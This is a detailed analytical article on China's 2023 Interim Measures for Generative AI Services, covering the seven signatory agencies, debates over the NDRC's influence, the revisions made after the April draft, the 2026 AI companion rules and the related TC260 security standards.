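# The National Development and Reform Commission and China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

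## The July 2023 order and the seven agencies that issued it

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Measures) set rules for companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar tools to the public in mainland China. Seven central government agencies signed them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They were China's first binding rules devoted to generative AI services.

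The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, led the drafting and is listed first on the order. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planning body, is listed second. The CAC had published the April draft for comment under its own name only. The July version had lighter requirements for companies and new passages supporting the industry, and some commentators have linked that change to the NDRC's involvement.

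### Whom the Measures bind, and to what

Article 2 of the Measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) limits them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a bank that runs a language model for its own staff, or a university laboratory that trains a model and releases nothing. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) valued both exclusions in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun. They wrote that the first reassured companies that wanted such tools for office work, and that the second removed much of the compliance work from the research stage.

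Article 22 defines a "provider" as any organisation or person that offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface, so a developer can be a provider without building a consumer app. If a service from abroad reaches users in China and breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to have the relevant bodies take "technical measures" against it.

Article 9 makes providers legally responsible as producers of online content, and Article 4 forbids output that Chinese law prohibits, including incitement to subvert the state, pornography, and false or harmful information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report it to the authorities. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, avoid infringing intellectual property, and have consent or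 another legal basis for using personal information. They may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user. They must also label generated images and video, guard against addiction among minors, and run a working complaints channel.

Article 17 requires a security assessment for any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. This is a review of the service's risks under existing state rules. The provider must also register its algorithm with the CAC under the agency's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. The Library of Congress noted in *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) that the April draft would have required a security assessment before any public launch. Inspectors may ask any provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works.

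Alongside these duties, Articles 3, 5 and 6 offer state encouragement for innovation, domestic chips and shared computing power.

### The signatories

| Agency | Head who signed | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Zhuang Rongwen | Online content, data and network security |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Zheng Shanjie | Economic plans, investment and prices |
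| Ministry of Education | Huai Jinpeng | Schools and universities |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Wang Zhigang | Research policy, state laboratories and major research projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Jin Zhuanglong | Manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry |
| Ministry of Public Security | Wang Xiaohong | Policing, including crime online |
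| National Radio and Television Administration | Cao Shumin | Broadcasting and online programmes |

These bodies do not all have the same standing. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) lists the NDRC and the four ministries among the departments that make up the State Council, China's central government. The broadcasting regulator is in the next tier, the organisations directly under the State Council. The CAC is listed among the State Council's administrative offices, but it is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, so the order's lead agency was both a Party and a government office.

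The NDRC descends from the State Planning Commission, which became the State Development Planning Commission in 1998. In 2003 that body absorbed the State Council's office for economic restructuring and part of the State Economic and Trade Commission, and took its present name (China Daily, 2006). It still does planning, but more loosely than the old commission did. It draws up annual and longer-term plans for the economy and society, proposes national targets, oversees the general price level and submits the national plan to the legislature on the State Council's behalf, according to Kooperation International, a German portal on research cooperation. *National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)*, a profile from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists foreign debt, investment, regional development and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, among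 its responsibilities.

The NDRC is third in the State Council's list of departments, after the ministries of foreign affairs and defence. It has ministerial rank, so it is not formally superior to the ministries that signed below it, but because it plans the whole economy, its work extends into all of their fields.

The NDRC's remit was also growing in 2023. In March the State Council proposed a National Data Administration under the NDRC, to take over duties in data and digital development (translated in part in DigiChina's *Translation: Establishing the National Data Administration*, 2023). The same reorganisation took duties away from the Ministry of Science and Technology. The plan printed in Zhengzhou Evening News (2023) moved the planning of high-tech industries to the industry ministry and divided the planning of science for social development between the NDRC and other departments.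 When the order came out in July, at least three of the seven agencies that signed it were gaining or losing powers over technology.

### From the April draft to the July order

The CAC put the draft on its website on 11 April 2023. A machine translation of the accompanying notice, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Cyberspace Administration of China draft of regulation* (2023), names the CAC alone as drafter. The draft had 21 articles, and the public could comment until 10 May, Cao (2023) reported in the China Daily article *China invites public opinion on generative AI draft regulation*. The comment period was therefore 30 days, counting both the first and last day, which is the usual legal minimum.

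The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted the Measures on 23 May, at its twelfth office meeting of the year. The signatures of the seven agencies' heads are dated 10 July, but the text was not public until 13 July. The CAC's web page, *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), is time-stamped 15:00 that day. Some accounts therefore date the Measures to 10 July and others to 13 July. The final text had 24 articles and came into force on 15 August.

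### Why seven agencies, and what six of them "agreed" to

Article 92 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) covers matters that fall within the powers of two or more departments of the State Council. The departments can either ask the State Council to make an administrative regulation, which is a higher form of law, or issue a joint order, which is a binding rule made in all their names.

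Article 9 of the State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017), as in force in 2023, says that departments must act jointly when a matter falls under several of them and it is too early for an administrative regulation. A rule that one of them issues alone is "null and void".

The Measures cut across departments. Article 16 assigns supervision of generative AI services to the authorities for cyberspace, development and reform, education, science and technology, industry, public security, broadcasting, and press and publication, each within its existing duties. Because of that list, an order issued by the CAC alone could have been challenged as void.

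The law does not settle exactly which agencies had to sign, because it contains no test for deciding when a subject falls within a department's powers. Article 16 of the Measures lists the seven signatories as supervisors, along with the press and publication authority, which did not sign. This may be because the Party's Central Propaganda Department performs that authority's functions, but no official explanation is on record.

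The rule on joint orders also provides little evidence about what happened in April. A draft for comment is not yet a rule, so Article 9 did not require the CAC to name other agencies on it. Article 17 of the same regulations did apply at that stage, and it requires the drafting body to consult other departments fully where a rule touches their duties. Its full Chinese text accompanies the State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017). The CAC was the only agency named on the draft, but this does not show whether the NDRC saw the text before 11 April or only afterwards.

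According to the order's one-sentence preamble, the CAC deliberated on and adopted the Measures at a meeting on 23 May, and the other six agencies "agreed" (同意). An English version on the legal database Lexis China, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), translates 同意 as "approved". That translation is possible, but it can suggest that the six agencies were reviewing the CAC's work as its superiors, and nothing in the order gives them that position.

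Under Article 95 of the Legislation Law, a ministerial or commission meeting decides on a departmental rule, but the preamble mentions only a meeting of the CAC, not one of the NDRC. It also gives no date for the agreement of the NDRC or any other agency. The order's number, No. 15 in the CAC's series, shows that the CAC was the lead agency. Article 30 of the State Council regulations requires the heads of all the issuing departments to sign a joint rule, which is then numbered in the lead agency's series.

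### The rank of the Measures

The Measures are a departmental rule (部门规章), which ranks below the laws of the National People's Congress and the State Council's administrative regulations. Although seven agencies issued them, the Measures have the same authority under Article 102 of the Legislation Law as a rule that a single ministry makes within its own field. The State Council can amend or annul them, and the issuing agencies must report them to the State Council for the record within 30 days of promulgation.

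The Measures' rank also limits their content, because Article 91 prohibits departmental rules from adding to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The Measures accordingly open by citing four statutes, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific and technological progress, and Article 21 refers the authorities to those and other laws for most penalties. The Measures create no fine of their own, but where existing law provides no penalty, the authorities can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

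The word "interim" in the title reflects an expectation of something more permanent. The State Council's legislative plan for the year, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), listed an AI law among the bills in preparation. No such law had followed by 2026, when a deputy justice minister, Wu Zeng, was still promising faster study of comprehensive AI legislation, as Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* reported. Meanwhile, the agencies have continued to issue joint rules. In April 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and three others issued interim measures on human-like AI companions and similar services (listed in Han Kun, 2026).

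### Two gaps in the record

Public comment closed on 10 May, the CAC adopted the text 13 days later, on 23 May, and the signatures followed on 10 July, after another 48 days. Establishing what the NDRC contributed would require knowing what happened to the text in each interval, and no public document shows this. Duan, Cai and Jin wrote that the final version had been heavily revised and had absorbed a wide range of public comments, but they did not say when the revisions were made.

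The first interval looks short for a thorough rewrite, though the CAC could have been revising while comments were still coming in. The second is long enough for real bargaining between agencies, or for a finished text to await signature at the six other agencies. The wording could still have changed after adoption on 23 May, because Article 29 of the State Council regulations has the agency's legal department revise a draft in line with views expressed at the meeting before the head signs it. The text that the CAC's meeting considered has never been published, so nobody outside government can compare it with the one that the seven heads signed.

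Some written account of the negotiations probably exists. Article 25 of the regulations requires the draft to go to the deciding meeting with an explanatory note that covers coordination with the other departments concerned. If the CAC followed the procedure, its members had such a note on 23 May, but the regulations do not require the agency to publish it.

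## What the NDRC's signature is said to show

Writers on Chinese AI policy have offered three explanations for the NDRC's name on the July order. One is that power over AI was passing from the CAC to the agencies responsible for economic growth. Another is that the CAC stayed in charge and gathered signatures for practical reasons. A third is that the whole leadership had turned towards growth by mid-2023, so the final text would have been softer whoever signed it. Some authors hold parts of more than one view, but each view leads to different expectations about later rules and which agency supervises.

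### A shift of power towards the growth agencies

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan (2025) make the largest claim for the NDRC's influence. They divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into periods, and list the CAC as the only key agency from 2020 to late 2022 but both the CAC and the NDRC from late 2022 to early 2025. In this later period, they write, the NDRC became a central coordinator of AI policy and challenged the CAC's dominance. They point out that it signed the Measures second, ahead of five other bodies. In their account, an agency's influence in China depends partly on where its name appears on major regulations and partly on whether it coordinates their implementation, and this ranking affects budgets and careers.

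Singer and Sheehan's other evidence is the "macro-policy orientation consistency evaluation", in which new regulations must be assessed for their likely effects on the economy, and on business sentiment in particular. The aim is to stop one department from undermining the growth policy of the rest. A content regulator that wanted a strict rule would then have to consider how it might affect investment, and the economic planners would gain a say in fields outside their own. Singer and Sheehan say the NDRC is trying to make these evaluations a regular part of government. They do not say that the Measures went through one, and they give no example of an AI rule that changed as a result. The evaluations are therefore evidence of the NDRC's general standing, but not much evidence about the July text.

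Two commentaries from 2023 make similar arguments but give the NDRC a smaller part. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* found the signatures of the industry and public security ministries unsurprising, since both already applied the data security and privacy laws. It took the listing of the NDRC and the Ministry of Science and Technology above those two as a clear sign of emphasis on innovation. However, it expected the science ministry, rather than the NDRC, to act as a counterweight to the CAC. The science ministry had just become the office of a new Party commission on science and technology.

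In a guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng compared the draft with the final version and concluded that the CAC had a "less prominent role". They expected other authorities, such as the science ministry, the industry ministry and the NDRC, to oversee the promotion of AI. That is a reasonable guess given what these bodies normally do, but the clauses on promoting AI don't assign the work to any agency.

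### The CAC as drafter and collector of signatures

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, described the CAC as plainly the leading agency. It raised its concerns with the Party's Central Committee and, once the Committee had approved a subject for regulation, wrote the draft, often drawing on experts from think tanks attached to the industry or science ministries. When the draft was ready to be finalized, the CAC brought in other ministries as co-signatories. According to Sheehan, this won the support of agencies that might otherwise have obstructed the rule, and it made enforcement easier because more bodies could take part.

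Carnegie published this paper three days before the Measures became public, so Sheehan was describing how the CAC had acted until then. He did not expect the CAC to keep its position indefinitely. Its main business was online content, and he thought its lead might weaken as regulation moved to self-driving vehicles, finance or advanced research. He expected the science and industry ministries to gain from this.

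On this account, the NDRC's signature is unremarkable, because the CAC needed partners and the NDRC was a useful one. The account fits the sequence of events in 2023, when the CAC published a draft alone and six other agencies then agreed to a later text. It is less helpful in explaining why the later text was so much less strict. The CAC may have made concessions to win the other agencies' support, but Sheehan's model does not show how much it had to concede or which agency demanded it.

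He later co-wrote the Carnegie paper, which attributes a much larger role to the NDRC. The two papers agree more than they seem to, since Singer and Sheehan also write that the CAC kept control of defining and carrying out content policy.

### A leadership that wanted growth

The argument that China's top leaders changed their minds starts with the economy. Singer and Sheehan put growth in 2022 at 3.1 per cent and youth unemployment in June 2023 at 21.3 per cent. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and American export controls of October 2022 threatened their supply of advanced chips. These conditions gave the government reasons to regulate a promising industry lightly, regardless of the balance of power between its ministries.

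The official questions and answers issued with the Measures also give, as the first reason for the rules, the need to carry out Xi Jinping's instructions and the decisions of the Party centre. They quote Xi at a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, on the need to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. That meeting took place on 28 April 2023, 17 days after the CAC had published its draft and while the public could still comment on it. The CAC therefore had a direct reason to revise its text, even if no other agency had asked it to.

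Still, the quotation is broad enough to support either a strict or a lenient rule. Sheehan saw no sign, up to July 2023, that Xi was managing AI regulation in detail. He thought Xi set a direction and left the choices to others, so an instruction from the Politburo does not rule out hard bargaining among the agencies that had to interpret it.

The legal scholar Angela Zhang only partly shares this view in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She argues that Chinese AI rules work largely as signals. Officials and judges in China answer to their superiors, so they watch new legislation for signs of what the leadership wants and adjust their enforcement to match. Investors look for the same signs. After the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, she writes, the top leadership urgently needed to restore confidence, and the softened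 Measures signalled to both business and regulators that growth was now the priority.

However, Zhang explains the softening of the text by rivalry between agencies. She thinks the final version appears to be a compromise after intense negotiation between the CAC and other authorities, and that the factions in favour of AI development had won. She calls the science ministry, the industry ministry and the NDRC "important countervailing forces" against the CAC's strict proposal. In her account, the ministries pushed for the changes with a motive supplied by the leadership. She cites no record of the negotiations and does not single out the NDRC. She says more about the science ministry, because the final Measures added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which that ministry oversees, to their legal basis.

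One of her examples supports the broader explanation better than it supports the explanation about rival agencies. In September 2023, two months after the Measures, the CAC proposed relaxing its rules on sending data abroad, following complaints from businesses and investors. Most transfers would no longer need a security assessment. The CAC drafted this proposal to loosen its own controls, which suggests that it was also under pressure to support growth.

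### What the order of names can tell us

Singer and Sheehan rely on the NDRC's position in the list, as does The China Project. This part of the argument can be checked against the State Council's standard order for its departments, in which the NDRC comes third, after foreign affairs and defence. Education, science, industry and public security follow in that sequence, with some other departments in between, and the broadcasting regulator belongs to a lower tier. The signatures on the Measures start with the CAC, as the lead agency, and the other six follow the State Council's order exactly.

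Other joint documents follow the same pattern. The revised Cybersecurity Review Measures of December 2021 govern security reviews of, among other things, large internet platforms seeking to list abroad. Thirteen bodies issued them, with the CAC listed first and the NDRC second, followed by the ministries of industry, public security and state security. This was a year and a half before the generative AI Measures, in the middle of the technology crackdown, when the growth agencies were not seen as gaining influence.

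The industry ministry followed the same convention as the CAC when it led a January 2024 document on "future industries". Zhang lists the seven bodies behind that document, with the industry ministry first, then education, science, transport and culture, again in the State Council's order. The education ministry is second on that document and third on the Measures, where it comes before the science and industry ministries, and no commentator has inferred from this that it was gaining control of technology policy.

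The NDRC's second place therefore reflects protocol, and the only evidence left is that it signed. It would have come second on any CAC-led order it signed unless the foreign or defence ministry had also signed.

### Which rules the NDRC signed

The table sets the Measures beside the CAC's other main rules on algorithms and AI. Sheehan gives the signatories for 2021 and 2022.

| Rules | Issued | Issuing bodies, in order | NDRC? |
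|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | CAC, industry, public security, market regulation | No |
| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and other synthetic media) | November 2022 | CAC, industry, public security | No |
| Generative AI services (the Measures) | July 2023 | CAC, NDRC, education, science, industry, public security, broadcasting | Yes |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | March 2025 | CAC, industry, public security, broadcasting | No |
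| Human-like AI companions | April 2026 | CAC, NDRC, industry, public security, market regulation | Yes |

The NDRC was new to this group of rules in 2023. It had also been absent from the guiding opinions on algorithms that the CAC issued in September 2021 with eight other bodies, including the education, science and culture ministries. Its inclusion in 2023 therefore had to do with generative AI or with circumstances that year.

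The NDRC has not signed every later set of AI rules, which suggests that its signature in 2023 did not mark a lasting transfer of power. It did not sign the 2025 labelling rules, which require visible marks and hidden metadata on AI-generated material, but it did sign the 2026 rules on AI companions. The subject matter may explain the difference. Labelling mostly concerns content, whereas companion apps were part of the state's economic plans. Dong and Wang, two legal scholars writing in 2026, note that the State Council's 2025 "AI+" policy had called for faster development of companion-type applications. Generative AI likewise depends on data centres and public data, which fall within the NDRC's work.

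The NDRC's signature does not show who proposed the clauses on computing power and public data. Once the final Measures contained those clauses, the law on joint orders gave the CAC a reason to seek the NDRC's signature. The NDRC may have joined the process and asked for the clauses, or the drafters may have added them for other reasons and then needed the NDRC to sign.

### The companion rules as a second case

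The rules on human-like AI went through much the same stages as the Measures, so they provide a second example of the NDRC joining a text that the CAC drafted. The CAC published its draft alone on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reported heated discussion among people working on AI in China. Five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

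The final version is narrower than the draft, which covered any product or service that imitated a human personality and engaged in "emotional interaction" with the public. Jia and Long, of the law firm Han Kun, commented in January that this term might need clearer limits. The final version applies only to continuous emotional interaction, and it expressly excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research that do not involve it. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the rules mainly target long-term companionship and do not cover a single conversation with a customer service bot.

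The statement of principle in Article 3 also changed. The draft referred to preventing abuse and loss of control. The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated into Japanese, omits that phrase and gives equal weight to development and security, as the Measures do.

The final version keeps other strict parts of the draft. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), the draft included reminders after two hours of continuous use and security assessments for services above certain numbers of users. Both are in the final version. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists fines of up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, and up to 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 US dollars) where users are physically harmed.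 The NDRC has therefore signed a rule with heavier penalties than the 2023 order, so its signature does not guarantee leniency.

The companion draft, which the CAC issued alone in December 2025, also weakens an argument about 2023. The China Project and Zhang both thought it significant that the final Measures cited the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the April draft had not. In the companion draft, the CAC cited the same law, encouraged innovation and promised "inclusive and prudent" supervision, a phrase from the Measures. By then the CAC was using the language of growth without a co-signatory. The final companion rules, which the NDRC signed, no longer cite the law.

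### Who holds the powers

Singer and Sheehan's other measure of influence was which agency coordinates implementation. The text of the Measures gives their argument some support. A side-by-side comparison by Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun shows that the April draft named the CAC in five articles. The CAC would receive providers' security assessments (Article 6) and could set further requirements for training data (Article 7). Together with other departments, it could demand information from providers (Article 17), receive reports from users (Article 18) and impose penalties (Article 20).

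The final version of the Measures names the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in two articles. Article 16 lists eight supervising departments, with the CAC first and development and reform second. Article 20, on services from abroad, names the CAC alone. Elsewhere the text refers to "relevant competent departments" (有关主管部门), a term that includes the CAC without naming it.

The Measures also lack a clause naming a national coordinator, which is standard in comparable rules. Article 3 of the deep synthesis rules puts the CAC in charge of coordinating supervision nationwide, while the telecommunications and public security authorities work within their own duties. Article 16 of the Measures lists the departments but names no coordinator. This is the best textual evidence that the CAC lost influence in 2023, but it lost that influence to seven other departments at once, and the NDRC received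 no task that the others did not. The clause returned in 2026 in Article 4 of the companion rules, which makes the CAC the national coordinator and places the NDRC among the departments it coordinates.

In practice the CAC has kept the most important work under the Measures. Article 17 names no agency to receive the security assessments, but providers file their algorithms with the CAC. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had filed and received approval by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Measures took effect. Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services filed with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. They also describe specialised CAC teams that audited models, mainly to check that the models answered politically sensitive questions acceptably. A standards committee associated with the CAC wrote the detailed security requirements that developers had to meet.

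Sun and Zeng expected the CAC to use its power over foreign services to have them blocked in China. They compared this power to one in the Cybersecurity Law for stopping illegal information from abroad.

None of these authors reports an inspection, an approval or a penalty by the NDRC under the Measures. The companion rules give it a somewhat more definite role. Article 29 allows the NDRC and other departments to summon a company's legal representative or head when a service poses serious risks or a safety incident occurs. Security assessments go to the CAC's provincial offices, which review them every year and can inspect a provider on site. Article 30 names the NDRC among the departments that punish violations under existing laws. Where those laws provide no penalty, the CAC, the industry ministry, the police "and other departments" issue warnings and order corrections, but the article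 does not name the NDRC among them.

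## What was softened after the April draft, and who asked for it

The April draft required providers' training data and their models' output to be accurate. Under the Measures, providers need only take "effective measures" on both points. Sun and Zeng describe this as a shift from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. Fujio Kawashima of Kobe University, in a 2025 discussion paper for the Japanese research institute RIETI, called it a sudden turn towards innovation after a draft that leaned very heavily towards control.

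The table sets the main provisions side by side. It follows the Chinese texts in Cai Peng's comparison and Han Kun's redline.

| Subject | April draft | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Art. 2: covers developing and using products that serve the public | Art. 2: exempts organisations that offer the public no service |
| Training data | Art. 7: provider must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7: provider must take effective measures to improve them |
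| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: output must be true and accurate | Art. 4: effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, suited to the type of service |
| Users' real names | Art. 9: provider must require them | No such duty |
| Profiling of users | Art. 11: banned | No ban |
| Overreliance and addiction | Art. 10: precautions for all users | Art. 10: precautions for minors |
| Preventing a repeat of bad output | Art. 15: retraining or similar within three months | Art. 14: retraining or similar, with no deadline |
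| Security assessment | Art. 6: before any product is offered to the public | Art. 17: only for services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Art. 20: warning, public criticism, order to correct; then suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: the same first steps; then suspension only |

### How much each change mattered

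Some of the changes were smaller than they look. Article 2 of the draft already applied to products that served the public, but it left "the public" undefined and mentioned development as well as use. Sun and Zeng had asked whether the draft would cover a service licensed to a single company for its own staff. The final text removed most of that doubt.

Narrowing the security assessment requirement was also partly a clarification. The draft required every provider to apply to the CAC before launch, but it did so under existing assessment rules whose title already limited them to services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. Duan, Cai and Jin wrote that the new wording brought the Measures into line with those rules. Still, the maker of a simple image tool could reasonably have read the draft as covering it.

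Dropping the real-name requirement probably changed little for most chatbots. The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, also require real-name registration, as Singer and Sheehan note. Those rules cover text as well as images and voices, according to Han Kun's 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules. Duan, Cai and Jin warned that providers might still have to check identities under other rules. They suggested that the CAC removed the clause because people mostly use these services to converse, not to publish, and because a company that sells access through an API can hardly check each end user's identity.

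Dropping the profiling ban gave providers more freedom. The draft also barred them from sharing users' inputs with anyone else unless another law allowed it. The final Article 11 bars only unlawful sharing, which leaves room for sharing with the user's consent. Duan, Cai and Jin thought this fitted the Personal Information Protection Law better and would help providers use inputs to improve their models. The draft's Article 13 already required providers to deal promptly with requests to correct, delete or block personal information, and the final Article 11 added requests to see, copy or supplement it.

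The final Measures dropped the three-month deadline for retraining and also narrowed the kinds of output that require it. The draft covered any output that did not meet the rules, and since the rules required accuracy, an ordinary factual mistake would have been enough. The final Article 14 applies to illegal content.

### A false answer under both texts

A case from Hangzhou shows the difference. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. It admitted the error after the user showed it the university's admissions information, and suggested that the user sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan, Zhejiang's provincial legal newspaper reported in January 2026.

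Under the April draft, the answer itself would have broken Article 4, however careful the company had been. The user could have reported it to the CAC under Article 18, and Article 15 would have given the company three months to stop the model from producing it again. The authorities would have fined the company only if it refused an order to correct the fault or they judged the case serious. But every factual error would have put a provider in breach, and no developer knew how to build a language model that never made one.

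Under the Measures, the question is whether the company took effective steps to improve accuracy. A wrong campus is hardly the kind of "false and harmful information" that Chinese law prohibits, so the duties on illegal content in Article 14 would probably not apply. The user could still complain to the company, through the channel Article 15 requires, or to the authorities under Article 18. The authorities might treat an invented report of a riot differently. If they considered it illegal, the company would have to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter.

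The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise and that the offer of compensation did not bind the company either. It also found that the company had taken reasonable care, because it used accuracy measures common in the industry and warned users about errors, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds that the court treated the output as a service rather than a product, so a user has to show fault and harm. Neither version of the rules dealt directly with private claims for damages like this one, but Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG considers the court's fault-based approach aligned with the Measures. That approach would have been hard to reconcile with a rule that all output must be true.

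### Duties that stayed or grew

The political limits on content did not loosen. The final Article 4 kept the draft's bans on subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and added bans on content that endangers national security or damages the country's image. It dropped one vague category, content that "may disrupt" the economic or social order. Article 4 also applies to users of the services, whereas the draft's list covered only providers.

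The final text added several duties. Providers must report illegal content and lawbreaking users to the authorities, sign service agreements with registered users, and publish how they handle complaints and how quickly. The draft required providers to suspend or cut off users who broke the law or violated business ethics or social morality, for instance by sending spam. The final version of this rule applies only to illegal activity and allows milder responses, such as a warning, but it requires providers to keep records.

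Article 19 requires a shorter list of information from providers than the draft did, but it also requires them to give inspectors "necessary" technical and data support. Sun and Zeng read this as requiring the actual training data and algorithms, where the draft had required only descriptions. The wording allows this reading but does not quite require it. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

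The authorities can still fine providers under the other laws that Article 21 cites, even though the final measures dropped the fine in the April draft.

### Companies and scholars

The best-documented pressure to change the draft came from outside the government. Singer and Sheehan describe unprecedented pushback from China's AI policy community. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, many of which were reflected in the final version. Large technology companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. Baidu had a particular interest because it had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the draft appeared.

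Sun and Zeng say the revision appears to have been influenced by input from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, and from research institutes affiliated with bodies such as the industry ministry. According to Duan, Cai and Jin, the looser rules on data and accuracy took account of technical limits that the industry had raised, and the three-month deadline had been widely disputed.

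Most of this evidence is that the CAC's changes match what critics wanted, which is not proof. But the critics' influence would explain details that broader explanations do not, such as why the CAC dropped the deadline but kept the duty to retrain. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) also shows that outsiders had influenced earlier rules. Companies persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes" in the 2022 rules, and public anger over the treatment of food-delivery workers led to protections for them in the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. The NDRC signed neither set of rules, so outsiders could influence the CAC's texts without the NDRC's help.

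### The Politburo, the economy and the ministries

The Politburo's call on 28 April to foster an innovation ecosystem came in time to affect the revision. The official questions and answers quote it, and also cite the need to support the technology while dealing with false information, privacy, data security and bias, and the need to carry out existing laws. They mention neither the public comments nor a request from any ministry. The Politburo's call could have made the CAC more willing to accept criticism, but it was too general to show the drafters which clauses to cut.

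The weak economy fits the timing of the changes less closely. Besides slow growth and youth unemployment, Singer and Sheehan point to a 10 per cent fall in property investment, local governments that could not pay salaries, and the protests of late 2022 against Covid lockdowns. Much of this was already known when the CAC published its strict draft in April, as were the American chip controls and the success of ChatGPT. The youth unemployment figure was for June, after the CAC had adopted the text. Economic trouble helps explain why the leadership wanted to help the industry, but not why the CAC rewrote its April draft a few weeks later.

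Pressure from other ministries is plausible, and Angela Zhang's account of a compromise between agencies depends on it. But Singer and Sheehan, Sun and Zeng, and Duan, Cai and Jin cite no comment by the NDRC on the April draft. The closest these accounts come to a ministry's view is input from institutes linked to the industry ministry. Officials normally consult one another in private, while companies and professors publish their opinions, so outsiders' role will tend to look larger in the record than it was. The softened clauses also show little sign of the NDRC, because they deal with accuracy, privacy, security reviews and penalties rather than investment or planning.

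### From general duties to numerical tests

Much of the detail missing from the Measures reappeared in technical standards. Between May and July 2023, while the Measures were under revision, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published lists of 48 planned standards. Sun and Zeng count three specifically about generative AI.

On 29 February 2024 the committee issued TC260-003, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* ("Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service"). It is a technical document, not a law, but it instructs providers to assess themselves against it and submit the results when they file a service with the authorities. The 35 organisations that drafted it included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, SenseTime, Huawei Cloud and the State Information Center, an institute under the NDRC.

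The document lists 31 risks, and a sample passes if it contains none of them. Eight of the risks concern "core socialist values", including subversion and harm to the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the main thresholds but moves most of them into an annex of reference methods.

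| Test | Threshold | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or harmful material in a data source | No more than 5% | Main text |
| Training data: people check at least 4,000 items | At least 96% pass | Annex |
| Training data: software checks at least 10% | At least 98% pass | Annex |
| Output: at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% pass | Main text, with the method in the annex |
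| At least 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused | Annex |
| At least 300 questions it should answer | No more than 5% refused | Annex |

In a test of 1,000 questions, a model can give up to 100 answers that contain a listed risk and still pass. That is far more lenient than requiring all output to be true. In the refusal tests, a model must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions but no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political.

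Accuracy on ordinary facts remained a softer duty. Both documents call for providers to take technical measures to reduce errors, but neither sets a pass rate for correct answers. A chatbot would therefore fail for often producing separatist slogans, but not for inventing a campus.

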